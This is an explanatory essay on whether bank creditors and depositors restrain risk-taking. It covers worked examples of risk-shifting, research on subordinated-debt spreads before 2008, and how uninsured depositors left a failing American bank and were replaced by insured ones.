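# Do investors and depositors restrain bank risk-taking? The evidence before and after 2008

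## What is market discipline, and what would count as evidence of it?

Market discipline is the restraint that a firm's funders place on its risk-taking. A bank's funders are its depositors, its bondholders and other lenders, and its shareholders. When they notice that the bank has become riskier, they can demand a higher return, decline to renew their funding or sell their shares. Managers who depend on that money may then reduce risk, or may avoid taking it in the first place because they expect this reaction. The speech *Three observations on market discipline* (Knight, 2003) identifies two channels for this discipline, the cost of funding and its volume. Knight, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own and use, called market discipline necessary but not sufficient for financial stability.

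Market discipline involves two claims that people often merge, that investors see risk and that banks take less of it as a result. Bond prices could track a bank's risk closely without its managers changing their behavior, and this is much of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

### Who loses when a bank fails

A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities. The bank funds nearly all of them with deposits and other borrowing, and the rest with shareholders' equity, which is what shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything at its stated value and repaid every debt. Leverage is the ratio of assets to equity. At 25 to 1, a 4% loss on the assets wipes out the equity.

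When a bank fails, shareholders lose first, followed by holders of subordinated debt (bonds that the bank repays only after depositors and ordinary creditors), other lenders without collateral, and finally depositors. Small depositors lose nothing, because a deposit insurer (in the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) pays them and takes over their claim on the bank. Insurance covers deposits only up to a limit, which in the United States has been $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category since October 2008. Under American law, uninsured depositors rank equally with the insurer, and the two share any shortfall in proportion to their claims. Subordinated creditors are paid only after the insurer has recovered its full claim. The Federal Reserve and US Treasury's *The Feasibility and Desirability of Mandatory Subordinated Debt* cited this to Congress as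 an argument for using such debt as a cushion.

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by 80 of insured deposits, 10 of uninsured deposits, 6 of subordinated debt and 4 of equity. If the assets fall to 96, the shareholders have nothing left. At 90, the subordinated creditors have nothing either, but the depositors can still be repaid in full. At 81, the bank can cover only nine-tenths of its deposits, so the uninsured depositors lose 1 and the deposit insurer loses 8.

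### Why shareholders and creditors want different things

Now suppose the managers swap this bank's safe assets for a gamble that is equally likely to leave 110 or 90. (The example ignores interest and values each claim at its average payout.) The assets are still worth 100 on average, but the gamble changes how the claimants share that 100.

| Claim | Value before | If assets reach 110 | If assets fall to 90 | Expected value after |
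|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 4 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Subordinated debt | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Deposits | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 90 | 100 |

Equity rises from 4 to 7, and the combined value of deposits and subordinated bonds falls from 96 to 93. Creditors get at most 96, while shareholders collect everything above that and can lose no more than the 4 they have in the bank. Economists call this risk-shifting, meaning a choice that makes the shareholders' claim more valuable by moving possible losses to creditors, insurers or the public. Here the subordinated bonds, worth 6, bear the whole expected loss of 3, which is why such bonds attracted so much attention as a gauge of risk. The Federal Reserve staff study *Using Subordinated Debt as an Instrument of Market Discipline* (1999) argued that their holders, like bank supervisors, are exposed to losses and gain nothing when a gamble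 succeeds. Equity, however, gains value as the assets become riskier, other things equal.

Shareholders can gain even from a gamble that loses money on average. If the assets were equally likely to end up worth 106 or 80, their average value would be only 93, but the average value of the shareholders' stake would still rise from 4 to 5.

Creditors who see the gamble before they lend can protect themselves. To get 96 back on average, they need a promise of 102, since the average of 102 and 90 is 96. Shareholders then keep 8 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, an average of 4, which is what they had without the gamble. The higher price of debt therefore removes their reason to take it. No price is high enough for the worse gamble, because creditors would average only 93 even if they took all the assets in both outcomes, so a sensible lender would refuse. Levonian (2001), in *Subordinated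 Debt and the Quality of Market Discipline in Banking*, modelled the same mechanism more formally and showed how the market pricing of subordinated debt changes the risks that shareholders want, but concluded that such debt has few advantages over equity as a source of discipline.

A guarantee removes creditors' incentive to restrain risk. Suppose a government stands behind the full 96 of debt. Creditors now expect 96 whatever happens, shareholders expect 7, and together they hold claims worth 103 on assets worth 100. The extra 3 is the guarantor's expected bill, since it has an even chance of paying out 6. Nobody who funds the bank has any reason to object. Haubrich and Thomson (2007), in *Credit Spreads and Subordinated Debt*, described this as the core problem of deposit insurance: depositors with a guarantee have little incentive to ask for a higher rate or take their money out. This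 is a form of moral hazard, greater risk-taking by those who expect others to bear the losses. An insurer could in principle restore the incentive with a premium that rose with the bank's risk, so economists criticize mispriced insurance more than insurance itself. Creditors who expect a rescue will behave in much the same way even without a written guarantee.

The example is simplified in several ways. It treats managers as acting in the shareholders' interests, and they may not. Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, pointed out that a manager whose pay hardly varies with performance holds something closer to a bond than a share, and may be more cautious than shareholders want. Both groups of investors also dislike a manager who is lazy or lends badly.

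Subordinated creditors sometimes want a bank to take more risk. Suppose the bank's assets fall to 90, making the subordinated debt worthless, and the bank can take a further gamble that would leave it with either 100 or 80. The subordinated creditors now have an even chance of getting their 6 back and nothing to lose, while depositors and the insurer stand to lose 10 if the gamble fails. The Federal Reserve study acknowledged that these creditors' incentives reverse near insolvency. This is a problem for the policy because supervisors most want creditors to restrain banks that are close to failure.

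Even when everyone is well informed, the price of debt may not stop a bank from taking risks. If the original gamble paid 120 or 90 instead, creditors would again ask for 102, and shareholders would still make 9 on average. The managers would go ahead, and the bank would have an even chance of failing. Bliss argues more generally in *Market discipline and subordinated debt* that a rational manager takes on a riskier portfolio if it earns enough extra return to pay the higher cost of funds. Accurate pricing discourages gambles that don't earn enough to cover that cost, but it doesn't discourage risk as such. Creditors also have no reason to charge for the damage that a failure would do to other banks and their customers. Market discipline could therefore work as its advocates describe and still leave banks riskier than the public would like.

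### Monitoring and influence

Bliss and Flannery divided market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its securities. Influence means that managers respond to a change in those prices by counteracting the deterioration behind it. The same distinction applies when investors withdraw money instead of marking down a price. Market discipline requires both, as Flannery and Bliss (2019) repeated almost two decades later in *Market Discipline in Regulation*. They added that few of the many papers on the subject had dealt with the whole question. Bliss had already complained that most studies of market discipline in banking were studies of monitoring.

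The two require different evidence. Suppose a bank's loans go bad and its credit spread, the extra yield it pays over a safe bond of the same maturity, rises by 50 basis points (half a percentage point). That rise is a sign of monitoring. If riskier banks regularly pay higher spreads or lose more of their uninsured deposits, that is good evidence of monitoring.

Influence is harder to establish. If the same bank then sells some of its riskier loans, its managers may have reacted to the spread, but they may equally have reacted to their own loan reports or to a supervisor's order. To credit the investors, a researcher has to show that the bank took less risk than it would have without their pressure, and no one can directly observe what it would have done.

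A test can also miss influence that exists. If managers avoid a gamble because they know how bondholders would react, the spread doesn't move and there is no response to measure. Bliss and Flannery conceded that their test, which found little sign of influence, would miss such cases and probably gave a lower bound on influence. A sensible definition of influence has to include deterrence, so that it covers any case where a firm takes less risk because of what investors did or were expected to do.

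A test of market discipline should also distinguish pressure in an emergency from routine pressure. Investors can force a firm to act in an emergency. When lenders refused to renew the short-term debt of the American railway company Penn Central, its managers had to file for bankruptcy, and a bank run has a similar effect. But the proposals that regulators were considering around 2000 relied on steady pressure that would steer managers away from danger while the bank was still sound. A run that closes a bank is good evidence that creditors can act, but rather weak evidence that they kept the bank safe beforehand.

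### Direct and indirect discipline

The Federal Reserve study also distinguished direct from indirect discipline. Direct discipline works through the bank's own funding. Managers have a reason to limit risk if they expect it to make issuing debt substantially more expensive or funding scarcer. Indirect discipline works through people who watch the price of the bank's existing debt and act on it. Supervisors might examine the bank sooner, limit its activities or require more capital. Other private firms might, for example, refuse to trade derivatives with it.

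The study noted that indirect discipline requires investors only to respond to different information from supervisors, not to know more. It can work even if managers do not care about the price, provided that a supervisor does. Some advocates wanted to go further and make intervention automatic once the yield on subordinated debt rose high enough. Bliss traced this idea to the American savings and loan crises of the 1980s, in which regulators delayed dealing with failing lenders and, on several economists' accounts, greatly raised the eventual cost to taxpayers. The objection is that yields also move for reasons unrelated to default, so an automatic trigger would catch some sound banks and miss some weak ones.

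In the indirect channel, a market signal prompts a supervisor to restrain a bank. The signal is useful, but investors do not deserve all the credit for the restraint, because it also depends on the supervisor's willingness to act.

### Four conditions

Several writers have listed what market discipline needs. Lane (1993), in *Market Discipline*, discussing borrowers in general, named open capital markets, information about existing debts, no expectation of a bailout, and a borrower who responds to market signals. Crockett (2001), in *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech by Knight's predecessor, asked for information, the ability to process it, the right incentives, and mechanisms for exercising discipline. The World Bank's *Market discipline* reduces the list to information, means and incentives. The lists overlap heavily, and four conditions cover most of what matters for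 banks:

1. Investors can see the risk.
2. They expect to bear the loss.
3. They can act in time.
4. Managers respond.

Investors can find it hard to see how much risk a bank is taking. Crockett argued that markets tend to undersupply information, because whoever gathers it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. He cited how little the trading partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had known about its positions. He also argued that investors can rank banks by risk reasonably well at a given moment and still miss a danger that is building up in all of them together. In a boom, asset prices are high and spreads narrow, so measured risk tends to be lowest close to the peak. This matters for reading almost any study in this field, because a researcher who compares banks with one another could find good monitoring in a year when the market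 as a whole was badly wrong.

The guarantee in the worked example removed the expectation of loss. This condition depends on what creditors believe, so a law that imposes losses on them satisfies it only if they think the government will let those losses happen.

Uninsured depositors can often leave within a day, but subordinated bondholders usually have to wait until their bonds mature or sell them to someone else. Once bondholders have lent at a fixed rate, managers can raise the bank's risk at their expense. Covenants, which give bondholders some say over a firm's conduct, only partly prevent this. The Federal Reserve study counted the long maturity as an advantage, because bondholders cannot start a panic by withdrawing their money, and relied on regular new issues to make managers face the price of risk. Crockett worried that funding costs may rise too late to stop the build-up of risk,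 and that limits on the volume of funding, though more effective, may also come too late.

Bliss observed that managers may have little immediate reason to care what their bank's bonds yield if the bank can pay for its plans out of its own earnings. Indirect discipline also requires the supervisor to respond.

### Why regulators came to rely on investors

By the late 1990s American supervisors had come to doubt that they could keep up with the largest banks on their own. The Federal Reserve study gave several reasons. The end of limits on interstate banking had produced very large and spread-out organisations, the legal barriers between banking and other kinds of finance were coming down, and new financial techniques let banks exploit the gap between the risk regulators measured and the risk banks were running. Heavier regulation might only push business to firms that were not banks. Investors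 were numerous and already watching the banks, and market prices combined what they knew. Another advantage described in the study was that market discipline puts the burden of proof on the bank, which has to persuade investors that it is safe if it wants to borrow, while under supervision the supervisor has to show that the bank is unsafe.

In the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, Congress directed the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to study whether large banks should have to issue subordinated debt. Their report supported using the prices of such debt in supervision but did not recommend a mandate, because most large banks issued the debt voluntarily and the extra benefit of requiring it was too uncertain.

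The international version came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets common standards for bank capital. In a 1999 consultation paper quoted by Bliss and Flannery, the Committee asserted that market discipline gives banks strong incentives to operate in a "safe, sound and efficient manner". A Committee working paper of September 2001 repeated the sentence and added an incentive to hold a strong capital base. Neither statement separates monitoring from influence. *Basel II* (2004) then made market discipline the third of three pillars. The first required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The second was review by supervisors, and the third was disclosure, which required banks to publish information about their risks and capital so that investors could judge them.

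The new accord relied more on banks' own risk assessments to set their capital requirements, which made disclosure more important. The Basel Committee's *The Third Pillar* (2003), a draft of the disclosure chapter, made some disclosures a condition of using particular methods. But publishing information helps mainly with the first of the four conditions. It doesn't give creditors a new reason to expect losses, an earlier chance to act or influence over managers. Within four years of the accord, a financial crisis showed how little creditors had done to restrain leverage.

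The third pillar remained in place after the crisis. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and applications*, part of its current rulebook, still states that the pillar aims to promote market discipline through disclosure. In December 2025, the Committee's *Machine-readable Pillar 3 disclosure* opened a consultation on making the same information readable by computers.

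## Do subordinated debt spreads reveal how risky a bank is?

Before 2008, much of the research on whether investors monitor banks focused on subordinated debt. Its holders share a bank's losses but not its gains, so the yield they ask for should depend heavily on how likely the bank is to fail. Large banks' subordinated bonds also trade among investors, so researchers had prices to study. From about 1989, riskier American banks paid higher spreads. There was much less evidence that supervisors could use an individual bank's spread to judge its risk or to get an early warning.

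### The standard test

Most of the studies fitted some version of the same equation to data on many banks:

*spread = a + (b × risk) + (c × other features) + error*

Researchers usually measured the spread against US Treasury bonds. They measured risk with indicators such as the share of the bank's assets in overdue loans, its leverage or its credit rating. The other features include the bond's maturity and size, whether the bank may repay it early, and wider market conditions.

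The coefficient *b* is the spread-risk sensitivity. Suppose risk is measured by overdue loans as a share of assets, and *b* is 40 basis points per percentage point. A bank with overdue loans at 2% of assets then pays, on average, a spread 40 basis points higher than an otherwise similar bank at 1%. A *b* clearly above zero is evidence that investors distinguish riskier banks from safer ones.

A *b* close to zero is harder to interpret. Investors may be unable to see the risk, or they may see it and expect the government to cover their losses. The researcher may also have chosen a poor measure of risk. American policy towards bank creditors changed a good deal between 1984 and 1993, which gave economists a chance to distinguish between the first two explanations.

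### Continental Illinois and the early results

In July 1984 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004) recount in *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt* that the FDIC bought $1 billion of preferred stock in the bank's parent company, which immediately put the money into the bank as equity. Because the money went in through the parent, the rescue also protected holders of the parent's subordinated bonds. Remarks by the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises nationally chartered banks, encouraged investors to expect the same treatment for other large banks.

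Studies of this period found little sign that spreads followed risk. In *Market Discipline in Regulating Bank Risk*, Avery, Belton and Goldberg (1988) found no significant link between spreads and risk measures taken from banks' accounts in data from 1983 and 1984, and judged the disciplinary benefits of subordinated debt to be "relatively small". The Continental rescue can't explain results from before July 1984, but Covitz and colleagues say subordinated creditors already had considerable protection at the start of the 1980s.

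Later papers usually list Gorton and Santomero (1990), *Market Discipline and Bank Subordinated Debt*, alongside Avery's study as finding no link in the same years. But their undated working paper, *Market Discipline and the Valuation of Bank Subordinated Debt*, argued that a straight-line equation is the wrong tool. Subordinated creditors' incentives reverse near insolvency, so their spread need not rise steadily as risk rises. The working paper used an option-pricing model to estimate how much a bank's assets would have to fluctuate to justify the yield on its debt. Risk measured this way was related to the banks' accounting figures. Other researchers found that interest rates on large certificates of deposit varied with bank risk in the mid-1980s. That would be odd if subordinated creditors were indifferent to risk, because the depositors had less to lose in a failure.

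### What changed between 1984 and 1993

In the second half of the 1980s, the FDIC began to handle bank failures differently. In a "purchase and assumption" transaction, another bank takes over the failed bank's deposits and some or all of its assets. This let the FDIC keep the bank's business going without protecting the parent company, or even all of the bank's own creditors.

Congress then passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA), which required the FDIC to resolve failed banks in the way that cost it least. This left less room for rescuing uninsured creditors. The law also created a system called prompt corrective action, under which supervisors must impose tighter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity drops below 2% of its assets, supervisors normally have 90 days to place it in receivership. After 60 days,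 the bank can't make payments on its subordinated debt without their approval. A 1993 law put depositors ahead of a failed bank's other unsecured creditors.

Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, tested whether yields reflected bank risk as the government's willingness to absorb investors' losses changed between 1983 and 1991. They found no significant link between yields and accounting measures of risk before 1989, but did find one afterwards. They concluded that investors had responded rationally to the government's changing position. Several later studies of the 1990s also found that riskier banks paid more.

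This is fairly strong evidence that the earlier spreads were flat because investors expected a guarantee, not because they couldn't judge banks. Investors in the same market began to distinguish between the same kinds of bank once they had more to lose. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since other things also changed in the late 1980s, including which banks were selling bonds. Flannery and Sorescu added that their evidence did not establish that investors could control banks.

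### Were bond markets as tough on banks as on other firms?

Spreads could respond to risk, but too weakly. To test for this, Morgan and Stiroh (1999), in *Bond Market Discipline of Banks*, compared banks with other companies, using 4,104 fixed-rate bonds that American firms issued between 1993 and 1998. Banks or their parents had issued 574 of them. Some of these bonds were subordinated and others were not. The bank bonds paid an average spread of 70 basis points, against 126 for the rest, but they also had better ratings and shorter maturities.

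They estimated how much each step down the credit-rating scale added to the spread, separately for banks and for other firms. After they controlled for constant differences between issuers, the two sets of estimates were statistically indistinguishable, so investors charged banks about as much for a worse rating as they charged other firms.

Morgan and Stiroh then matched 497 of the bank bonds to the issuers' balance sheets. Even at a given rating, banks with more trading assets paid higher spreads, and so did banks with more credit card loans. Trading positions can change quickly and are hard for outsiders to follow. This test is more demanding than most because it checks whether investors price the risks in a bank's portfolio before the loans go bad.

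Among banks with more than the average $85 billion of assets, Morgan and Stiroh could no longer show that the mix of assets affected the spread. The link looked weakest for the eleven banks that the Comptroller had identified to Congress in 1984 as too big to fail. It was also weak for bonds on which the two main rating agencies disagreed, which Morgan and Stiroh took as a sign that the bank was hard to understand. Splitting the sample leaves fewer bonds in each group and makes a real link harder to detect, so the size result is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that FDICIA had not convinced all investors that the government would let large banks fail.

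Using credit ratings for this comparison is also a problem, because a rating agency that expects the government to rescue a bank may give the bank's bonds a better rating. The expected rescue would then both lower the spread and improve the rating, so the difference in spread between one rating and the next would look normal.

Sironi (2001), in *Testing for Market Discipline in the European Banking Industry*, got around this by using Moody's and Fitch ratings of banks' own strength, which leave out any support from governments or owners. The sample covered subordinated bonds that European banks issued from 1991 to early 2000. Investors charged riskier banks more, except when a government owned the bank or guaranteed its debts. This comparison is useful evidence because the banks with and without a guarantee were in the same region and issued bonds in the same decade. Spreads also became more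 sensitive to risk during the 1990s. Sironi attributed this to European monetary union, which made rescues seem less likely by taking monetary policy away from national central banks and constraining government budgets.

### What examiners knew that investors did not

Investors can only price the risks they know about, and bank examiners see much that investors don't. Examiners visit each American bank roughly every 12 to 18 months, look at individual loans and give the bank a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. In *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998) used these ratings to find out how much information bond investors lacked between 1989 and 1995.

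DeYoung and colleagues first used each bank's published accounts to predict the rating examiners would give it. If the accounts implied an average rating of 2.3 and the examiners gave the bank a 3, the difference of 0.7 counted as bad news that only the examiners had. The researchers then combined these differences for all the nationally chartered banks that a parent company owned, and found that they predicted later changes in the spread on the parent's subordinated bonds. Spreads took several more months to reflect what the examiners had found.

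Such a difference might partly reflect public information that isn't in the accounts, such as news reports. But adding the parent's bond rating and its ratio of market value to book value to the prediction changed little. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 2001), the published version, also found that investors price in the regulatory action that the examiners' information makes likely. A spread therefore partly reflects what investors expect supervisors to do, so it isn't a fully independent check on them.

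These results count against replacing examinations with bond prices, but the prices can still be useful between examinations, as an examiner's knowledge goes out of date. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther, who found that examiners' ratings predicted banks' financial distress better than published accounts did when the ratings were less than six months old, but worse when they were older.

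### What else moves a spread

Even well-informed investors don't set spreads by default risk alone. They also want extra yield on a bond that is hard to sell, and this liquidity premium can be large. An early version of *Market Discipline in Banking Reconsidered*, by Covitz, Hancock and Kwast, cites research finding that US Treasury notes yielded on average 0.43 percentage points more than comparable Treasury bills in 1987. The US government issued both, so default risk cannot explain the gap. The gap is more than half the average spread that Morgan and Stiroh later recorded on new bank bonds.

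Spreads also depend on taxes, the bank's right to repay early, the supply of other bonds, and the extra return investors demand for bearing risk in general, which can rise or fall without any change at the bank. Haubrich and Thomson reported evidence that default risk accounts for as little as 25% of a measured credit spread on average.

Birchler and Hancock (2003) argued in *What Does the Yield on Subordinated Bank Debt Measure?* that the spread would be a misleading measure of risk even in a perfectly liquid market. In their model, better-informed investors buy the subordinated debt, and the bank has to make it more attractive to them than its senior debt. Suppose, for example, that safe bonds pay no interest and that ordinary investors think the bank has a 90% chance of surviving the year. If the bank fails, senior creditors get back 60 for every 100 they lent, and subordinated creditors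 get nothing. Ordinary investors will then buy senior debt that promises 104.4 for every 100 lent.

Investors who have received good news put the bank's chance of survival at 95%. They would break even on subordinated debt that promised 105.3. But they could instead buy the senior debt, which they value at 102.2, so the bank has to promise 107.6 on the subordinated debt to attract them. Of the resulting spread of 7.6 percentage points, only 5.3 compensates buyers for the risk they think they are taking. Birchler and Hancock call the other 2.3 an incentive premium, and its size depends on how much investors disagree and how much senior creditors would recover if the bank failed.

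A researcher with hundreds of bonds can average away much of this noise and still estimate *b*, but a supervisor looking at one bank cannot. Bliss made this point using data supplied by Morgan and Stiroh. Ratings helped to explain spreads, with a statistically significant relationship, but spreads predicted ratings poorly.

The difficulty is worse when few banks are in trouble. Suppose 10 of 200 banks are weak, and supervisors flag any bank whose spread passes some limit. If they flag 8 of the 10 weak banks and a tenth of the 190 sound ones, 19 of the 27 flagged banks will be sound. This is a serious objection to proposals, such as one from the economists Douglas Evanoff and Larry Wall, to make the spread a trigger for supervisory action.

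Supporters of using spreads can fairly reply that every other indicator of a bank's condition is noisy too, and that a supervisor can combine several of them. In one study of the 1990s that Bliss reviewed, risk measures and controls explained 60% to 65% of the variation in bond yields. He pointed out that the rest might be random or might be information that the accounts and ratings had missed, and that researchers can't tell which from this kind of study. Researchers can also estimate a spread from a model of default, which Haubrich and Thomson favored because it removes much of the effect of liquidity and taxes.

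A separate weakness is that a study comparing banks at one moment can't show whether spreads rise before a problem becomes obvious or only afterwards. Bliss knew of only one study that had tackled this directly, in which Richard Randall examined 40 large bank companies that got into difficulty between 1980 and mid-1987. Stock returns, bond ratings and examiners' ratings all gave little warning of trouble, even when the accounts already contained signs of it. Randall looked at bond ratings rather than yields, in a period when creditors expected rescues, so his finding is weak evidence about spreads in the 1990s. But nobody had produced convincing evidence that markets did anticipate trouble.

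### Which banks choose to issue

A bank that would have to pay a high spread can decide not to issue bonds, so studies of newly issued debt omit the spread it would have paid. Suppose investors would charge a safe bank 80 basis points and two equally risky banks 100 and 200. The risky banks' average spread would be 70 points higher than the safe bank's. If the bank facing 200 waits for a better time to issue, the data show a gap of only 20 points, and investors appear far less sensitive to risk than they are.

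Covitz and colleagues tried to correct for this, using data on the fifty largest American bank companies in each quarter from 1985 to 2002. They first estimated the probability that each company would issue subordinated debt, based on its size, its riskiness, market conditions and its confidential supervisory rating. The rating was useful because the bank's managers knew it and investors did not. They then used the result to adjust the spread equation for the banks that did not issue any. The table shows how many percentage points five risk measures together contributed to the spread on average, with and without the adjustment.

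| Period | Bonds in the sample | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 31 | −0.02 | 0.69 |
| 1988–92 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 1993–2002 | 232 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Without the adjustment, spreads for 1985–87 show no sensible relationship with risk, as in the early studies, but once it is made, the five measures are jointly significant and riskier banks mostly pay more. Covitz and colleagues concluded that investors had not been completely indifferent to risk even after the Continental rescue, but still thought discipline was relatively weak before 1989.

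That conclusion rests on just 31 bonds, and the estimates for three of the five risk measures have the wrong sign. The estimate for loans at least 90 days overdue implies that raising their share of assets by 0.1 percentage points would add about 0.6 points to the spread, which is hard to believe. The early studies seem not to have proved that investors ignore bank risk, but this one is weak evidence that they respond to it.

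After 1988 the adjustment makes little difference, so selective issuing doesn't overturn the main finding that spreads had come to reflect risk. The fall in sensitivity after 1993 is more surprising, since FDICIA was supposed to make creditors more careful. Covitz and colleagues suggested that investors expected supervisors to close weak banks sooner, leaving more for creditors to recover. If so, a smaller *b* can reflect smaller expected losses rather than less attention from creditors. The size of the fall is uncertain, because in the early version of their companion paper they found sensitivity about equal before and after the reform.

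The selection problem remains when researchers use the prices of bonds already in circulation. A bank that has never issued bonds has none to trade. A risky bank that has stopped issuing will have older bonds, which trade less often and carry a larger liquidity premium. Its spread may be high partly because its bonds are old, which would make investors seem more sensitive to risk than they are. Selection can therefore bias estimates of that sensitivity in either direction. One argument for requiring banks to issue subordinated debt regularly was that it would reduce this distortion.

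A bank's decision not to issue subordinated debt is also informative about its risk. The final version of the companion paper, Covitz, Hancock and Kwast (2004), in *Market Discipline in Banking Reconsidered*, found that riskier banks were less likely to issue subordinated debt in the two later periods, but not in 1985–87. They saw this as the bond market penalising risky banks. The pattern depends on how one adds up the risk measures. In their published estimates for 1993–2002, the five measures together clearly affected the decision to issue, but three of them pointed towards riskier banks issuing more. A bank can also replace bonds with other funding, such as deposits raised through brokers, and Covitz and colleagues accepted that the penalty might have little effect on the risks managers chose.

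### Spreads on the eve of the crisis

Haubrich and Thomson reviewed this evidence in March 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began. Banks with higher spreads had riskier balance sheets and weaker earnings, but when a bank's risk changed, its spread did not change in any consistent way. They attributed this to changes in the general price of risk, which can hide changes in a single bank's risk. In principle, a spread could even fall while the bank was becoming more likely to default.

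They also found that when a bank's long-term spreads were unusually high compared with its short-term ones, the bank tended to become riskier soon afterwards, even after allowing for its accounts, its credit rating and the current level of its spreads. Even so, they judged the evidence too weak to justify forcing banks to issue subordinated debt.

Researchers also had little chance to test spreads against actual failures. Most of the available prices came from the previous 10 to 15 years, when banks had generally done well, and the banks that did fail were mostly too small to have traded subordinated bonds. The studies showed that investors could rank large banks by risk in fairly good times, but they did not address Crockett's worry about dangers common to all of them.

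## Do uninsured depositors leave risky banks, and soon enough to matter?

Uninsured depositors can put more direct pressure on a bank than its subordinated bondholders can, because they can withdraw their money at short notice. They also supply much more of its funding. At the end of March 2026, uninsured deposits made up 43.2% of all deposits at American banks, according to IntraFi's *Research Brief*, which cites FDIC data.

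Uninsured depositors tend to withdraw money from weak banks, but they often do so late, and the banks can often replace it with insured deposits.

### Early evidence on large deposits

In the 1980s, American deposit insurance stopped at $100,000, so holders of larger certificates of deposit (deposits repaid on a fixed date) had some money at risk. The rates on these certificates already varied with bank risk. *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?* (Martinez Peria and Schmukler, 2001) found that depositors in Argentina, Chile and Mexico demanded higher rates from weaker banks and withdrew money from them.

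In *Bank Failures*, a review of research on why banks fail, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) cite that work to support the point that the effect of deposit insurance depends on its credibility. A depositor who doubts that the insurer can pay still has a reason to watch the bank.

Their review also covers several studies of single episodes, which suggest that well-informed depositors can tell weak banks from sound ones. When Mexico's devaluation in late 1994 set off runs in Argentina, informed depositors withdrew from the weaker banks. In the German crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but deposits from other banks fell almost exclusively at banks that later failed. In India, informed depositors ran when a bank's solvency was in real doubt, but in a run that began with a rumor, they stayed while uninformed depositors left.

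Depositors can also leave because they expect other depositors to leave. By one estimate in the review, about two-thirds of withdrawals during the Greek debt crisis of 2014 and 2015 reflected worsening conditions, and the rest reflected fear that others would withdraw first. Deposit outflows are therefore a less reliable sign of bank risk than they appear.

Much of the older research is also limited because it uses each bank's total deposits. That total may hardly change at a bank that has lost a third of its deposits and replaced them.

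### Inside a failing bank

Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018, last revised December 2025) separated the two flows in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*. They studied an unnamed American bank with about $2 billion in assets that had made mainly home loans. The FDIC collected the bank's records after it failed, and the researchers used them to reconstruct every deposit account's daily balance from early 2006 onwards. They had asked for data on ten failed banks, but only this one's records were complete enough to use.

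An account counted as liquidated if its balance fell by at least 75% and stayed down for at least 61 days. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often accounts with some uninsured money were liquidated than otherwise similar insured accounts.

| Period | Checking and savings accounts | Term deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, with no sign of trouble | 2.5 | No clear difference |
| The year before September 2008 | No clear difference | 4.3 |
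| December 2008 to May 2009 | 7 | 8.2 |
| The bank's final year | 18 | 14.7 |

The final year began when the bank's federal regulator publicly ordered it to address problems that included too little capital and poor management. The local press reported the order within days. Uninsured depositors evidently noticed, and reacted more strongly to bad news about their own bank than they had to the general crisis.

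In October 2008, the insurance limit rose from $100,000 to $250,000. Among certificates of deposit that the change made fully insured, the liquidation rate fell from 8.1% in the 36 days before it to 5.1% in the 36 days after. The government's other emergency measures that month may explain part of the fall, but it is consistent with depositors watching the limit.

Uninsured depositors who left usually withdrew some of their insured money too. In the final year, most either emptied their accounts or drew them down to less than half the insurance limit. A bank can therefore lose a good deal of its insured funding when large depositors leave.

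More than half the balances in uninsured term deposits left the bank between mid-2007 and August 2008, well over a year before it failed. The bank also cut home lending sharply during this time. The withdrawals may have influenced that decision, but the housing market was collapsing, which gave lenders plenty of other reasons to stop. Heavy losses on loans, especially adjustable-rate mortgages, later brought the bank down. It had presumably made many of those loans before depositors began to leave, so withdrawals could discourage new lending but not undo the bad loans it already held.

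### How the bank replaced its depositors

In its last year the bank took in nearly $400 million of insured term deposits from new customers. This was about a third of its deposit base and roughly matched the deposits that had been withdrawn, so total deposits declined little. About half of the new money came in the final 90 days, after public filings had shown that the bank's capital was below the level at which supervisors normally have to close a bank.

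Institutions opened 81% of the new accounts, largely through internet listing services that show the rates different banks offer. Nearly all the institutions that bought term deposits were credit unions or other banks, and most had never dealt with this bank before. They were well able to judge its loan book, but they had no reason to, because they usually kept each deposit just under $250,000 and so insurance covered it.

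The bank attracted deposits with high rates. For most of that year, it paid more on one-year certificates of deposit than 95% of its competitors. American law caps a weak bank's rates at 75 basis points above the national average, and this bank stayed within the cap, paying about 69 basis points above average on new accounts. On $400 million of deposits, that premium comes to less than $3 million a year, or about 0.14% of the bank's assets.

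The inflows undid the discipline because they replaced almost all the lost funding, at an extra cost that was small for a bank in such trouble. The bank also had a perverse incentive to pay that cost, because the closer it came to failure, the more likely it was that the FDIC would have to repay the new depositors.

When insured deposits replace uninsured ones, the insurer bears more of the risk. If the assets of the hypothetical bank described earlier fall to 81, its uninsured depositors lose 1 and the insurer loses 8. If the uninsured depositors have already left and 10 of new insured deposits have replaced theirs, the insurer loses all 9. The total loss is the same, and it may even be larger because the new money lets a failing bank stay open longer. The real bank's failure cost the FDIC about 10% of the bank's assets.

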